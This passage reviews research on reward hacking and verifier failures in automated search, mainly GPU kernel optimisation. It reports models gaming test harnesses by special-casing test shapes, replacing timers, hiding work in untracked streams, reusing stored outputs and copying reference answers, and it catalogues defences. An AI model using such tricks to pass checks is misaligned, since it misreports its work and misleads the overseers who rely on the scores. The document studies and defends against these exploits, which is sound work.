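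Suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. The new model produces an extreme output once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves like the old one. Its average reward rises by more than 10, at a divergence of about 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same rise would take a divergence of at least 50. When true value is light-tailed, a divergence of 0.0003 can hardly change it, so the increase in reward comes almost entirely from error.

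This construction does not require value and error to be independent, but a related theorem about selecting high scorers does. It concerns the average true value of candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, that average falls back to the average of all candidates if

- value and error are independent, and value has a finite mean,
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed, and
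- extreme values are much rarer than equally extreme errors, by a factor that grows faster than the threshold itself.

The last condition fails in fields where true successes can also be enormous, so a top score there may be deserved. Kwa and colleagues prove that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

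The construction proves that bad models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that divergence would grow along with reward. They also tested two open reward models, networks that score text by how much people would like it. On text generated by a chat model, the larger one's scores were roughly normally distributed. A search for text that would fool it found a passage scoring 2.24, against 0.33 for the chat model's usual output. But the passage was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. These results offer some reassurance about learned reward models, but they don't apply to hand-written scoring programs, where one division by zero can produce an infinite score.

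Picking the best of n samples carries less of this risk than reinforcement learning, because it cannot make any output more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the winner's reward grows no faster than a power of log n, even for some moderately heavy tails. The bound does not cover power-law tails such as 1/x³, and it limits only how high the score can go, so the winner may still be mediocre.

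### Errors that are larger for bad candidates

Light-tailed errors can also make a longer search counterproductive if they are larger for bad candidates than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a question whose correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n normal scores lies near μ + σ√(2 log n). Even if correct answers score higher on average, wrong ones eventually overtake them when their scores are more spread out. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate crossover point,

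n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at about seven samples. If it is 1.25, this takes about 3,000 samples. A small difference in spread therefore determines whether the problem appears almost immediately or too late to matter in practice.

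Gui and colleagues reach the same conclusion for values on a continuous scale. If the scorer's error varies most among poor candidates, the top-scoring candidate can be worse than a random pick. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. In one simulated case, the scorer's ranking accuracy was 0.83 even though more search reduced true value. With 64 candidates, the highest score falls in the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time, and errors in that range barely affect an average over all candidates.

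To see how often this happens with real scorers, Gui and colleagues used public sets of 32 answers per question, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code. Failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. But 32 answers are too few to reveal a defect confined to the top 1% of scores, so the result is weak evidence that failures would stay rare in a search that draws thousands.

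Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on useful search even when errors are normal and equally large for all candidates. If a correct candidate is better than a wrong one by Δ, and the error has standard deviation σ, the largest useful pool is

1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)),

or about eight candidates when Δ = 2σ and about 90 when Δ = 3σ. This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which equal normal errors never made search harmful. The difference is that Dalal and colleagues assume exactly one correct candidate however large the pool grows, so every extra candidate is wrong. In ordinary sampling, correct candidates arrive too, and the formula is best read as a worst case.

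The experiments used beam search, which builds an answer one reasoning step at a time and keeps the highest-scoring partial answers. They compared one sample per step with a pool of 16. When the score was the model's own confidence in its text, the larger pool lowered accuracy by 5.4 and 3.9 points for two models and made no difference for a third. When the score came from a model trained to judge reasoning steps, the larger pool raised accuracy for all three, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

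### Over-optimising learned scorers

The best-known evidence that too much optimisation can reduce true value comes from Gao and colleagues. Human ratings cost too much to collect at the scale needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers, used each smaller model as a proxy, and measured how the answers it scored highest did on the large model.

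As optimisation against the proxy increased, the score on the large model first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the best-of-n results fitted

R = d(α − βd).

This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each further step along the curve takes many more samples. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 samples and tested its prediction at up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d). Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the decline was slower.

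By the earlier calculation, independent normal noise cannot cause such a decline. Gao and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the error depends on the true value, since the reward models they tested did not appear heavy-tailed.

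Those experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the human raters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They asked how much the proxy's training data limits the gain. In their theoretical model, M comparisons and a divergence of K can raise true reward by at most

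σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past the point where K reaches the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. Comparisons are the expensive checks here, and extra search cannot make up for having too few of them. Doubling the limit takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons.

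When Aouad and colleagues raised M from 600 to 300,000, the best true reward they could reach grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

A similar reversal can occur when a verifier guides the search step by step. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, ran beam search with a 7-billion-parameter verifier that scores reasoning steps. They increased the budget from one chain with one candidate per step to eight chains with eight candidates each. On MATH, a benchmark close to the verifier's training data, beam search remained competitive with the other methods. Accuracy began to fall at about five chains on olympiad problems and at about three on school science questions.

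Those curves come from 100 questions per benchmark, so the turning points are approximate. Larger test sets gave similar results. With five chains and five candidates per step, beam search raised accuracy on MATH from 70.6% for a single sample to 77.4%, but lowered it on the science questions from 56.0% to 44.8%. It also did worse than a single sample on commonsense and logic questions. On average, it generated more than 30 times as much text as the single sample.

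Noise is only part of the explanation. A step that just restates the problem is correct, so it can score well without bringing the solution closer. Accuracy on the science questions rose to 64.8% when Fadeeva and colleagues guided beam search with a model that predicts whether a partial answer will lead to a correct final answer.

### How a false success spreads

In the cases so far, a wrong winner did no further damage once the search had ended. In an evolutionary loop, it also shapes the candidates that follow:

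1. One candidate triggers a fault in the verifier and gets a score that no valid candidate can reach.
2. The high score makes it a frequent parent, so the language model often receives it as an example to improve on.
3. Most edits change a few lines and leave the exploit in place, so most of the offspring score highly too.
4. Sound programs, including real improvements, now rank below the offspring and rarely become parents.

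How quickly this happens depends on how strongly the system prefers high scorers and how often offspring inherit the exploit. Suppose each round replaces the whole pool, a program with the exploit is three times as likely as a sound one to become a parent, and 80% of its offspring keep the exploit. If its share of the pool is x, its share in the next round is

2.4x / (1 + 2x).

The exploit starts in one program in 1,000, spreads to more than half the pool in nine rounds and settles at 70%. It spreads because 3 × 0.8 is greater than 1. If fewer than a third of the offspring inherited it, it would die out. A real improvement spreads in the same way, so the fact that a new idea spreads quickly is not evidence that it is sound.

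Scoring a program again on fresh data removes the effect of a lucky measurement, while an exploit usually works every time. But many loops reuse the same test questions, so the luck persists. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the adopted version's score was inflated by about 14 points after 11 to 20 rounds with 16 questions, and by about 2 points with 256. Every later version must beat this inflated score, so the loop may reject real improvements. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but could not establish how many improvements the loop rejects this way. In the one setting where they drew new questions every round, the final gain was no larger than with reused questions.

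### What anchoring prevents and what it leaves

Training puts the error into the model's parameters, where deleting the false success from the collection no longer removes its influence. Avestimehr and colleagues analyse this kind of feedback in their NOVA model. Let Q_t(x) be the probability that the generator produces candidate x in round t, let s_t(x) be the score that x receives in retraining, and let η set the strength of the update. Without any pull back towards the original model, retraining gives

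Q_{t+1}(x) ∝ Q_t(x) · exp(η s_t(x)).

If an accepted candidate scores at least Δ higher in every round than a valid one the search has not yet found, the missing candidate becomes rarer relative to the accepted one by a factor of at least exp(ηΔ) per round. With η = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the cumulative factor exceeds 22,000 after 100 rounds. The probabilities of finding the missing candidate in each future round then have a finite sum, and Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the search may never find it, however long it runs. This lock-in can happen without verifier error, because correct early discoveries can also crowd out others.

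Anchored retraining adds a penalty of strength λ for moving away from a fixed base distribution B, such as that of the original model. The update becomes

Q_{t+1}(x) ∝ Q_t(x)^ρ · B(x)^(1−ρ) · exp(γ s_t(x)), with ρ = 1/(1 + λ) and γ = η/(1 + λ).

Because ρ is less than 1, the influence of old scores fades. If scores within a round never differ by more than L, and the generator starts at B, every candidate's probability stays between exp(−ηL/λ) and exp(ηL/λ) times its probability under B. With η = 0.1, L = 1 and λ = 0.05, no candidate becomes more than 7.4 times rarer or more common than under B. Any valid candidate that the base model can produce therefore has a fixed minimum chance of appearing in every round.

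Anchoring does not remove a false success from the collection or stop the verifier from accepting another. The generator can still produce a rewarded error several times as often as the base model would, and the contamination threshold still tightens as new discoveries become rarer. Anchoring also cannot reach candidates that the base model never produces, and those it produces very rarely may still take an impractical number of samples. Avestimehr and colleagues' guarantee that the search will eventually find every valid candidate holds only if there are finitely many, the base model can produce them all, and the verifier never accepts an invalid one. Their equations describe an idealised update to probabilities, which neural network training follows only loosely.

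The anchoring bound also depends on L, the largest difference between scores. A scoring bug that awards ten billion points makes exp(ηL/λ) so large that the bound no longer restricts anything. Capping the scores makes L small again, but a false success that reaches the cap can still outrank every sound candidate.

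## A detailed case: searching for faster GPU code

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once, and most large AI models run on GPUs. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. It might multiply two matrices, for example, or replace every negative number in a table with zero. PyTorch, a software library for building AI models, supplies standard kernels for common operations, but custom kernels can be much faster. Few people can write them well, so they are a good target for automated search.

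The true objective is a kernel that returns the same results as the standard one in less time. The verifier must therefore check that the output is correct and that the measured time is accurate. If either check is faulty, a worthless kernel can appear to set a speed record.

### How a kernel can pass without doing the work

Much of the research uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues released in 2025. It has 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete AI models. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch. The test harness runs the reference and the candidate program on random inputs, compares their outputs, and times both over repeated runs. The score is the speedup, which is the reference's time divided by the candidate's.

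The comparison covers only the inputs that the harness generates. KernelBench draws most of them from between 0 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves such inputs unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that returns the input unchanged if it has the exact dimensions used in the test, and otherwise runs a proper ReLU. The kernel scored a 374-fold speedup.

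The harness also has to tolerate small differences in output, because adding a million numbers in a different order changes the last digits through rounding. Some wrong programs produce outputs within that tolerance. One task multiplies a 32,768-by-32,768 table of predictions by a list of targets and averages a function of the results. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that matched the targets to the rows of the table instead of the columns. Averaged over a billion random entries, the wrong calculation gives almost the same number as the right one, so the kernel passed, with an 8.3-fold speedup.

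Timing is hard to check because a GPU runs queues of commands, called streams, while the main program continues. If the harness marks the start and end of the measurement in one stream, it misses work done in another. Single runs are also short and noisy, so the harness repeats them, which lets a candidate compute the answer once and return a stored copy on later runs. The candidate often shares memory with the reference and the timer, so it may copy the reference's answer or replace the function that reports the time.

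### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. This evolutionary search used language models to write and improve kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations and published a large archive of them.

The kernels were public, so outsiders could run them. Within about a day, one user reran a kernel that the archive listed as roughly 150 times as fast as PyTorch and found that it was about three times slower.

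The cause was a fault in how the harness handled memory. It ran the reference first, which left the correct answer in the GPU's memory. When the candidate then requested memory for its own output, it could receive the same block with the answer still in it. A kernel that wrote little or nothing there would pass the comparison, and would run very fast because it had skipped the work. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe the same kind of fault in KernelBench's harness, where a kernel that computed only part of its output could pass. They fixed it by running the candidate before the reference.

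Sakana acknowledged the problem within days. It said its system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, strengthened the harness and said it would revise the paper. As with GenProg's empty list, selecting programs by score is enough to explain the result.

Later that year Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They introduce robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. They also use language models to screen out incorrect kernels before running them on the GPU. Zhang and colleagues object that varying the input size cannot expose a shortcut like the one for ReLU, which switches to a genuine implementation at any size except the expected one.

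### Exploits that training reinforces

Reinforcement learning on kernel speed ran into similar faults. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 82 of the 250 implementations generated by an early version of their system moved work into extra streams that KernelBench's timer did not track. The average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. They report that changing the prompt was not enough to stop this workaround. They changed the harness to wait for every stream to finish before stopping the clock.

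Several other tricks turned up:

- Some kernels returned an object that looked like a result but did the calculation only when the harness compared it with the reference, after the clock had stopped. Users on GitHub discovered this one.
- Some reduced the batch size or other dimensions of the task.
- Some stored answers under the memory address of the input and returned them when the address came up again. New data at an old address should have exposed this, but in a few cases the stale answer was within tolerance.

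Li and colleagues now test each kernel on 1,000 random inputs, where earlier work used five. They also check that the output is an ordinary array that occupies memory. When a reward jumps sharply, a second model inspects the code, using the three most similar known exploits as examples. During training, they clip each reward at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which limits how much a single false success can change the model.

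Reliable timing took even more effort. Each candidate ran on its own GPU for 30 minutes, interleaved with the reference in random order, and the system discarded measurements that varied too much. A second GPU had to confirm, to within 10%, any speedup that was above threefold or more than double the previous best. At this rate, one GPU can time only 48 candidates a day.

With these repairs, the average speedup was 3.12 and the median 1.42. The fastest kernel, at 120-fold, accounts for 0.48 of that average, so the median is the better guide to a typical task. A very large speedup can still be genuine. One task is to multiply a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one, and the reference code does the full matrix multiplication. CUDA-L1 wrote code that only scales each row, which gives the same answer 64 times as fast.

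Baronio and colleagues trained a model called Kevin on 180 KernelBench tasks. An incorrect kernel received no reward, and a correct one received 0.3 plus its speedup. A copy of the reference has a speedup of 1, so it received 1.3. A model that can rarely write a working kernel gets most of its reward from copying, so training reinforces copying. In early experiments with smaller models, the researchers saw kernels that copied the reference, inherited its code, or fell back on it when their own code failed.

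They started again from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, but it still took a shortcut. When a task chained several operations, it rewrote the steps that needed little compute and left the heavier ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. The harness now gives no reward to any kernel that calls PyTorch's built-in operations or contains the statements used for fallbacks. These rules also reject some legitimate code. Another fix enlarged the inputs of many tasks, because with small inputs the fixed delay in starting a kernel made up much of the measured time.

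Baronio and colleagues conclude that reward hacking typically appears when a task is too hard for the model. But *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that more capable models hack rewards more often. Both may be right, since weak models have few other ways to earn a reward and strong ones can find more loopholes. The 2026 paper also reports that once a search found a shortcut, later attempts kept it, which is how a false success spreads in an evolutionary loop.

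### Nvidia's defences

The most detailed count of exploits comes from Nvidia. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) took 235 tasks from 124 AI models and had agents write faster kernels for them. Automatic checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 of about 4,060 submissions (14.5%).

| Exploit | Submissions rejected | How it works | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
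| Reduced precision | 259 | Calculates with fewer digits than the task specifies, then converts the result back | Tighter numerical tolerances |
| Altered timer | 134 | Replaces the functions that report elapsed time | Checking the memory addresses of those functions before and after the run |
| Hidden streams | 100 | Does the work in a stream the timer does not watch | Banning extra streams |
| Stored output | 67 | Saves the result during the correctness check and returns it during timing | Copying the inputs to a new memory address for every run |
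| Other types | 29 | Uses background threads or parallel branches, or skips the calculation after the first successful check | Counting threads, reading the code, and repeating the correctness check on new random inputs |

These figures count only the exploits that Lin and colleagues detected. Some submissions hid compiled machine code inside ordinary text, so nobody reading the source could see what it did. Because new exploits keep appearing, a person reviews every kernel that is a candidate for the benchmark's new baseline.

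The ban on using several streams also excludes some legitimate programs that use them to run independent work at the same time. Lin and colleagues accept this because the heavy calculations in language models gain little from using several streams.

One check needs no knowledge of the exploit. A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, and the chip can do neither faster than its hardware allows. The shortest possible time is therefore

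T_min = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second).

Lin and colleagues call this the speed-of-light bound. In one of their examples, the kernel has to do about 54 billion operations and move 126 megabytes of data. Nvidia's B200 chip could move the data in about 0.016 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the limit. If a kernel appears to run faster, either the measurement or the calculated limit is wrong, and someone has to investigate.

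Such a check would have caught the 374-fold ReLU speedup. The input and output each take up 6.4 gigabytes. The H200 chip used in that test moves at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so reading the input and writing the output takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. PyTorch's ReLU does little else, so it should already run close to that limit, too close for even a twofold speedup.

The limit also curbs the very large errors that mislead long searches. SOL-ExecBench scores a kernel by how far it closes the gap between a baseline and the limit. Matching the baseline earns 0.5 and reaching the limit earns 1, so no valid time can earn more than 1, however many candidates the search tries.

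Smaller exploits can still pass this check. Lin and colleagues note that a kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time. An exploit could fake a further tenfold gain without going below that minimum. The calculation also uses the size of the inputs but not their values, so a legitimate kernel that exploits repeated or structured data could trigger a false alarm.

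### When lower precision is legitimate

Reduced precision was the most common exploit in Nvidia's count, but AI developers often lower precision on purpose, because calculating with fewer digits is faster and many AI models work just as well that way. Whether it counts as cheating depends on how accurate the result has to be, which a speed score doesn't show.

Lin and colleagues allow lower precision inside a kernel if its inputs and outputs have the same format and the result stays within a tight tolerance. They set the tolerance for each task by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin.

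Changing the tolerance can reverse a benchmark's conclusion. At a tolerance of 10⁻³, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of KernelBench's single-operation tasks, with kernels that ran on average at 0.90 times PyTorch's speed. At 10⁻⁴, it solved only 83%, but the average speed rose to 1.25 times PyTorch's. The average rose because the stricter test mostly removed tasks that add up very many numbers, for which GPT-5.5's kernels tended to be slow. Adding that many numbers in a different order can cause an error of about 10⁻⁴, so a tolerance strict enough to catch every reduction in precision would also reject many correct kernels.

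The comparison is also fair only if the generated kernel and the PyTorch reference are allowed the same numerical precision. Nvidia chips since 2020 have a mode called TF32, which speeds up matrix multiplication by rounding the inputs. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line, but it is off in KernelBench's standard reference. A generated kernel could therefore appear much faster than PyTorch just by using TF32, even though PyTorch users could get most of the same speedup by adding that line.

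### How many wins survive a fair comparison

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, corrected both the baseline and the inputs by turning on TF32 for the reference and adding hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. Seven models each wrote five kernels per task without feedback, and the fastest correct kernel of the five counted.

Under the standard rules, GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, had an average speedup of 1.43 over PyTorch. With both corrections, its average speedup fell to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Its kernels still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and the other models' kernels did so on 40% to 51%.

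Most of the drop came from the baseline. On chains of operations, turning on TF32 cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden inputs alone cut it from 1.37 to 1.17. The baseline substantially changed at least one model's result on 59 of the 250 tasks, and the hidden inputs did so on 35, with only 6 tasks in both groups. An unfair comparison can therefore distort results more than wrong answers do, and correctness tests can't detect it.

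Three tasks in the benchmark had a different fault because their chain of operations always produces zero. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235. The output is mathematically correct, but the speedups don't measure skill at writing fast kernels. They would raise a geometric average over 100 tasks by 14%, compared with a speedup of 1 on each of the three. Zhang and colleagues removed these tasks.

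Zhang and colleagues then had two language models read the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat the fair baseline. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers reviewed these and judged two legitimate and four to be hacks, including the misaligned targets described earlier.

The low count depends on debatable judgements. One of the four hacks multiplies a long row of numbers and stops when the running product reaches exactly zero. Every later product is then zero too, unless the row contains an infinity or an invalid value, so many programmers would call this an optimisation. The count could also have been higher, because Zhang and colleagues left out eight kernels that only one judge flagged. They describe these as incorrect simplifications whose errors stayed within tolerance, but a user would still receive wrong code.

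A proof can cover inputs that tests don't include. *LARK* (2026) has language models prove in Lean that generated kernels are correct. On 24 runs with simple operations, GLM 5.3 proved 19 kernels correct and ran out of budget on the other five. GPT-6 Luna proved six and failed on 18. A failed attempt doesn't show that the kernel is wrong, so a search that accepts only proven kernels would reject some correct ones. A proof of correctness also doesn't show whether the measured time is real.

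AI may be able to do better than the average of 0.88, since the models had no chance to test and revise their code, and they date from May 2026. The result also applies only to 32-bit arithmetic. In a 16-bit format where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's average speedup on chains of operations was 1.63, even with the hidden inputs. Most of this speedup came from fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back.

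Later agents have done better against stronger baselines. *JustGoal* (2026) compared an agent's kernels with a library kernel and contest kernels for four operations. Using Claude Fable 5.1, the agent wrote kernels that were faster on average for all four. However, each session tuned a kernel for one input shape, and such a kernel may be slow on other shapes.

### Fast only where measured

Víctor Gallego, an AI researcher in Madrid, studied how often tuning fails to carry over in two papers. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced a benchmark of ten scientific tasks for Apple's GPUs, and *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) added twelve tasks from cryptography. In each round of the search, a language model revised the current best kernel, and the revision replaced that kernel if it scored higher on a few configurations, such as particular grid sizes. After the last round, the harness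 ran the winner once on a configuration the search had never measured.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 produced 53 kernels that beat their starting point by at least 5% on the measured configurations. Sixteen of them (30%) gave wrong results or failed to show a 5% gain on the held-out configuration. Nobody had told the models to game the test, and the task descriptions required code that works for any configuration.

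The 16 failures had several causes:

- Nine kernels were tuned to the measured configurations and ran slowly elsewhere. GPT-5.5's kernel for a three-dimensional Fourier transform was 2.95 times as fast as the starting code on the measured sizes but ran at 0.23 times its speed on a larger cube.
- Two gave wrong answers. One was 36.5 times as fast on the measured settings but used an incorrect constant in code that the search never ran.
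- Three used a strategy that suited the measured data, such as evenly spread values, and lost their advantage when the data changed.
- Two were harmless. The held-out configuration was already close to the hardware's limit, so even a real improvement had no room to show.

Reading the code would have exposed many of these kernels, because they test for particular sizes and switch to a special version. But one of the nine contained no such test. Opus 4.7 had rewritten a subroutine that the measured mode uses three times per thread and the held-out mode uses 15 times. In the held-out mode the kernel ran out of fast on-chip storage and slowed to about a third of the original speed.

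The 30% also leaves out some kernels that passed for the wrong reason. Three of the cryptography task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake, and models wrote a special branch for it in four cases. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches on those tasks, the branches written in response to it disappeared. One kernel's held-out result fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times. Hiding the configuration doesn't help if a model can guess it, for example because it is a common standard.

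Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, regard tuning a kernel to a particular input size as normal engineering, which is why they judged two of the flagged kernels, both with fixed dimensions, to be legitimate. Their hidden tests change the values of the inputs but never the size, while most of Gallego's change the size or another setting. A company that runs one model with fixed dimensions needs a kernel tuned to them, but the author of a general library needs one that works across many sizes. A team therefore has to decide before searching which conditions the kernel must handle, because the held-out check should vary those conditions.

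Gallego's experiments used one type of chip and one search per model and task. With only 53 wins, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 44%, and it could differ on other hardware or in longer searches. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one kernel again failed the held-out check, but because of a different special branch. One harmless case recurred, and one win did not.

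Gallego also proves how far the measured score can be trusted after a search. Suppose the harness draws N configurations at random, scores range over an interval of width B, and the search receives k bits of feedback in total. With probability at least 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the true average by no more than

B · √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

With ten rounds, three configurations and only one bit of feedback per round (whether the new kernel was better), the formula gives a margin of 1.33B at 95% confidence. This is wider than the whole range of scores, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The real harness reported detailed timings, which raises the number to about 67,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and a typical search may inflate its score much less. But measuring 530 configurations instead of three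 would make every check about 177 times as long, whereas Gallego's held-out check added one configuration at the end of the search.

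## How often search produces false successes in other fields

Automated program repair had this problem a decade before language models began writing much of the code. A repair system edits a faulty program until it passes a test suite, including at least one test it originally failed because of the bug. The best-known early system was GenProg, the one whose sorting program returned an empty list. In 2012 its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in open-source C programs.

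*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined those patches. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no patch produced the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts had checked only whether the program exited normally, not what it printed. Of the other 18 bugs, only two had a correct patch. Checking the output properly on the existing test inputs would therefore have removed 37 of the 53 false successes, and the remaining 16 needed better tests.

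Most of the patches that did pass amounted to deleting functionality. Such a patch can pass when one test triggers the bug and no test depends on the code around it. Some of these patches removed features that users wanted, and some opened security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. On these bugs, it found at least as many correct patches as GenProg, which has a much wider choice of edits.

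### A cache policy that kept everything

A recent case involves the KV cache, the memory that a language model uses while answering. When the model reads a prompt, it stores a set of numbers in the cache for every token (a word or part of a word), and it uses these numbers each time it writes another token. The cache grows in proportion to the prompt's length and can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy discards part of the cache once the model has read the prompt, and a good policy can discard most of it with little loss of accuracy.

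In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for such policies with CacheCraft, which runs on OpenEvolve. Each candidate has two short functions, one that scores the importance of every token and one that returns the positions of the tokens to keep. After checking that the code loads, the evaluator tests the policy on a small part of RULER (2% in the main run), a benchmark of tasks such as finding facts in long texts. Candidates that score above a threshold go on to a larger part (5% in the main run).

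The second function normally ranks the tokens and keeps the best k. In one run, a mutation removed this cutoff. The program then returned every token, so the language model worked with its full cache and the policy scored as well as no compression.

The evaluation cascade couldn't catch this because both stages measured accuracy, not the size of the cache. Adding more questions would not have helped, since a full cache also does well on questions not used in the search. A held-out check exposes an exploit only if it tests the condition that the exploit violates.

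Poudel and colleagues added the missing condition. A policy that picks single tokens must now return exactly the budgeted number of distinct positions, all inside the prompt. For a 4,096-token prompt at 88% compression, that is about 490 positions. The evaluator rejects any other output as invalid instead of giving it a low score. The rule is looser for policies that keep whole chunks of tokens. Their positions must be valid and distinct, and the count must match across a batch, but the chunk-selection code sets the count. A chunk policy that kept everything would meet those conditions, so enforcing the budget depends on the selection code.

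A known ceiling can also help expose false successes, as the hardware limit does for GPU kernels. Here the ceiling is the uncompressed model's score. The best policy from the search scored 84.6 on one model at 88% compression, against 69.2 for the strongest earlier method, but it scored below the uncompressed model in all four combinations of model and prompt length. A policy that matches the uncompressed model while apparently discarding 88% of the cache therefore deserves a closer look.

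The project also produced a policy that performed poorly outside the setting used in the search. The early searches scored policies that discarded only 12% of the cache, and the score rose from 76.9 to 85.5 over four versions. When Poudel and colleagues tried the fourth version at other settings, it was about 20 points behind existing methods at 25% compression and about 40 points behind at 83%. They then ran the search at 83% compression and replaced the signals that policies could use. The starting policy scored about 91.2, and the search added only about 0.2. With real gains that small, a single false success with a near-maximum score would have outranked everything the search found.

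### Gains that vanish on hidden tests

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports how often reward hacking occurred across thousands of runs in which three frontier models, in five agent configurations, tried to improve code step by step. The agents could see one set of evaluations, while the researchers kept another hidden. An optimisation counted as reward hacking if it raised the visible score without any gain on the hidden set. This happened in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimisation problems from programming contests.

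This definition covers much more than deliberate exploits. It includes a kernel tuned to the visible input sizes and a change that looked faster only because of a lucky measurement. It can also miss real exploits. For example, CacheCraft's full-cache policy would also have scored higher on hidden questions, so it would have counted as a genuine improvement unless the hidden evaluation also checked the cache size.

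The share of runs that counted as hacks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. That fits the earlier calculations, in which a longer search finds larger overestimates. But part of the rise may come from more runs having a visible gain, since a run can't count as a hack without one. Suppose two-thirds of visible gains are false at every stage. If 40% of runs have a visible gain after 10 steps and 87% have one after 100, the share of hacks still rises from about 27% to 58%.

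The same experiments tested a simple remedy called retrospection, which prompts the agent to criticise its own work, either at random or after a large jump in the visible score. On KernelBench, retrospection lowered the rate of hacking by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench, it did not consistently reduce hacking, and in some settings hacking increased. Even a 19-point cut from the average hacking rate on KernelBench would leave more than half of the optimisations without a real gain. A trigger based on jumps can also miss a program that overfits through many small steps.

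Hidden tests can also measure how far a whole piece of software falls short. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a visible suite that tests each feature separately. A hidden suite combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, and a hidden test might require all three in one query. The score of interest is the gap

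Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Nearly every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, so those tests hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Pass rates for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, although size explained only a modest part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

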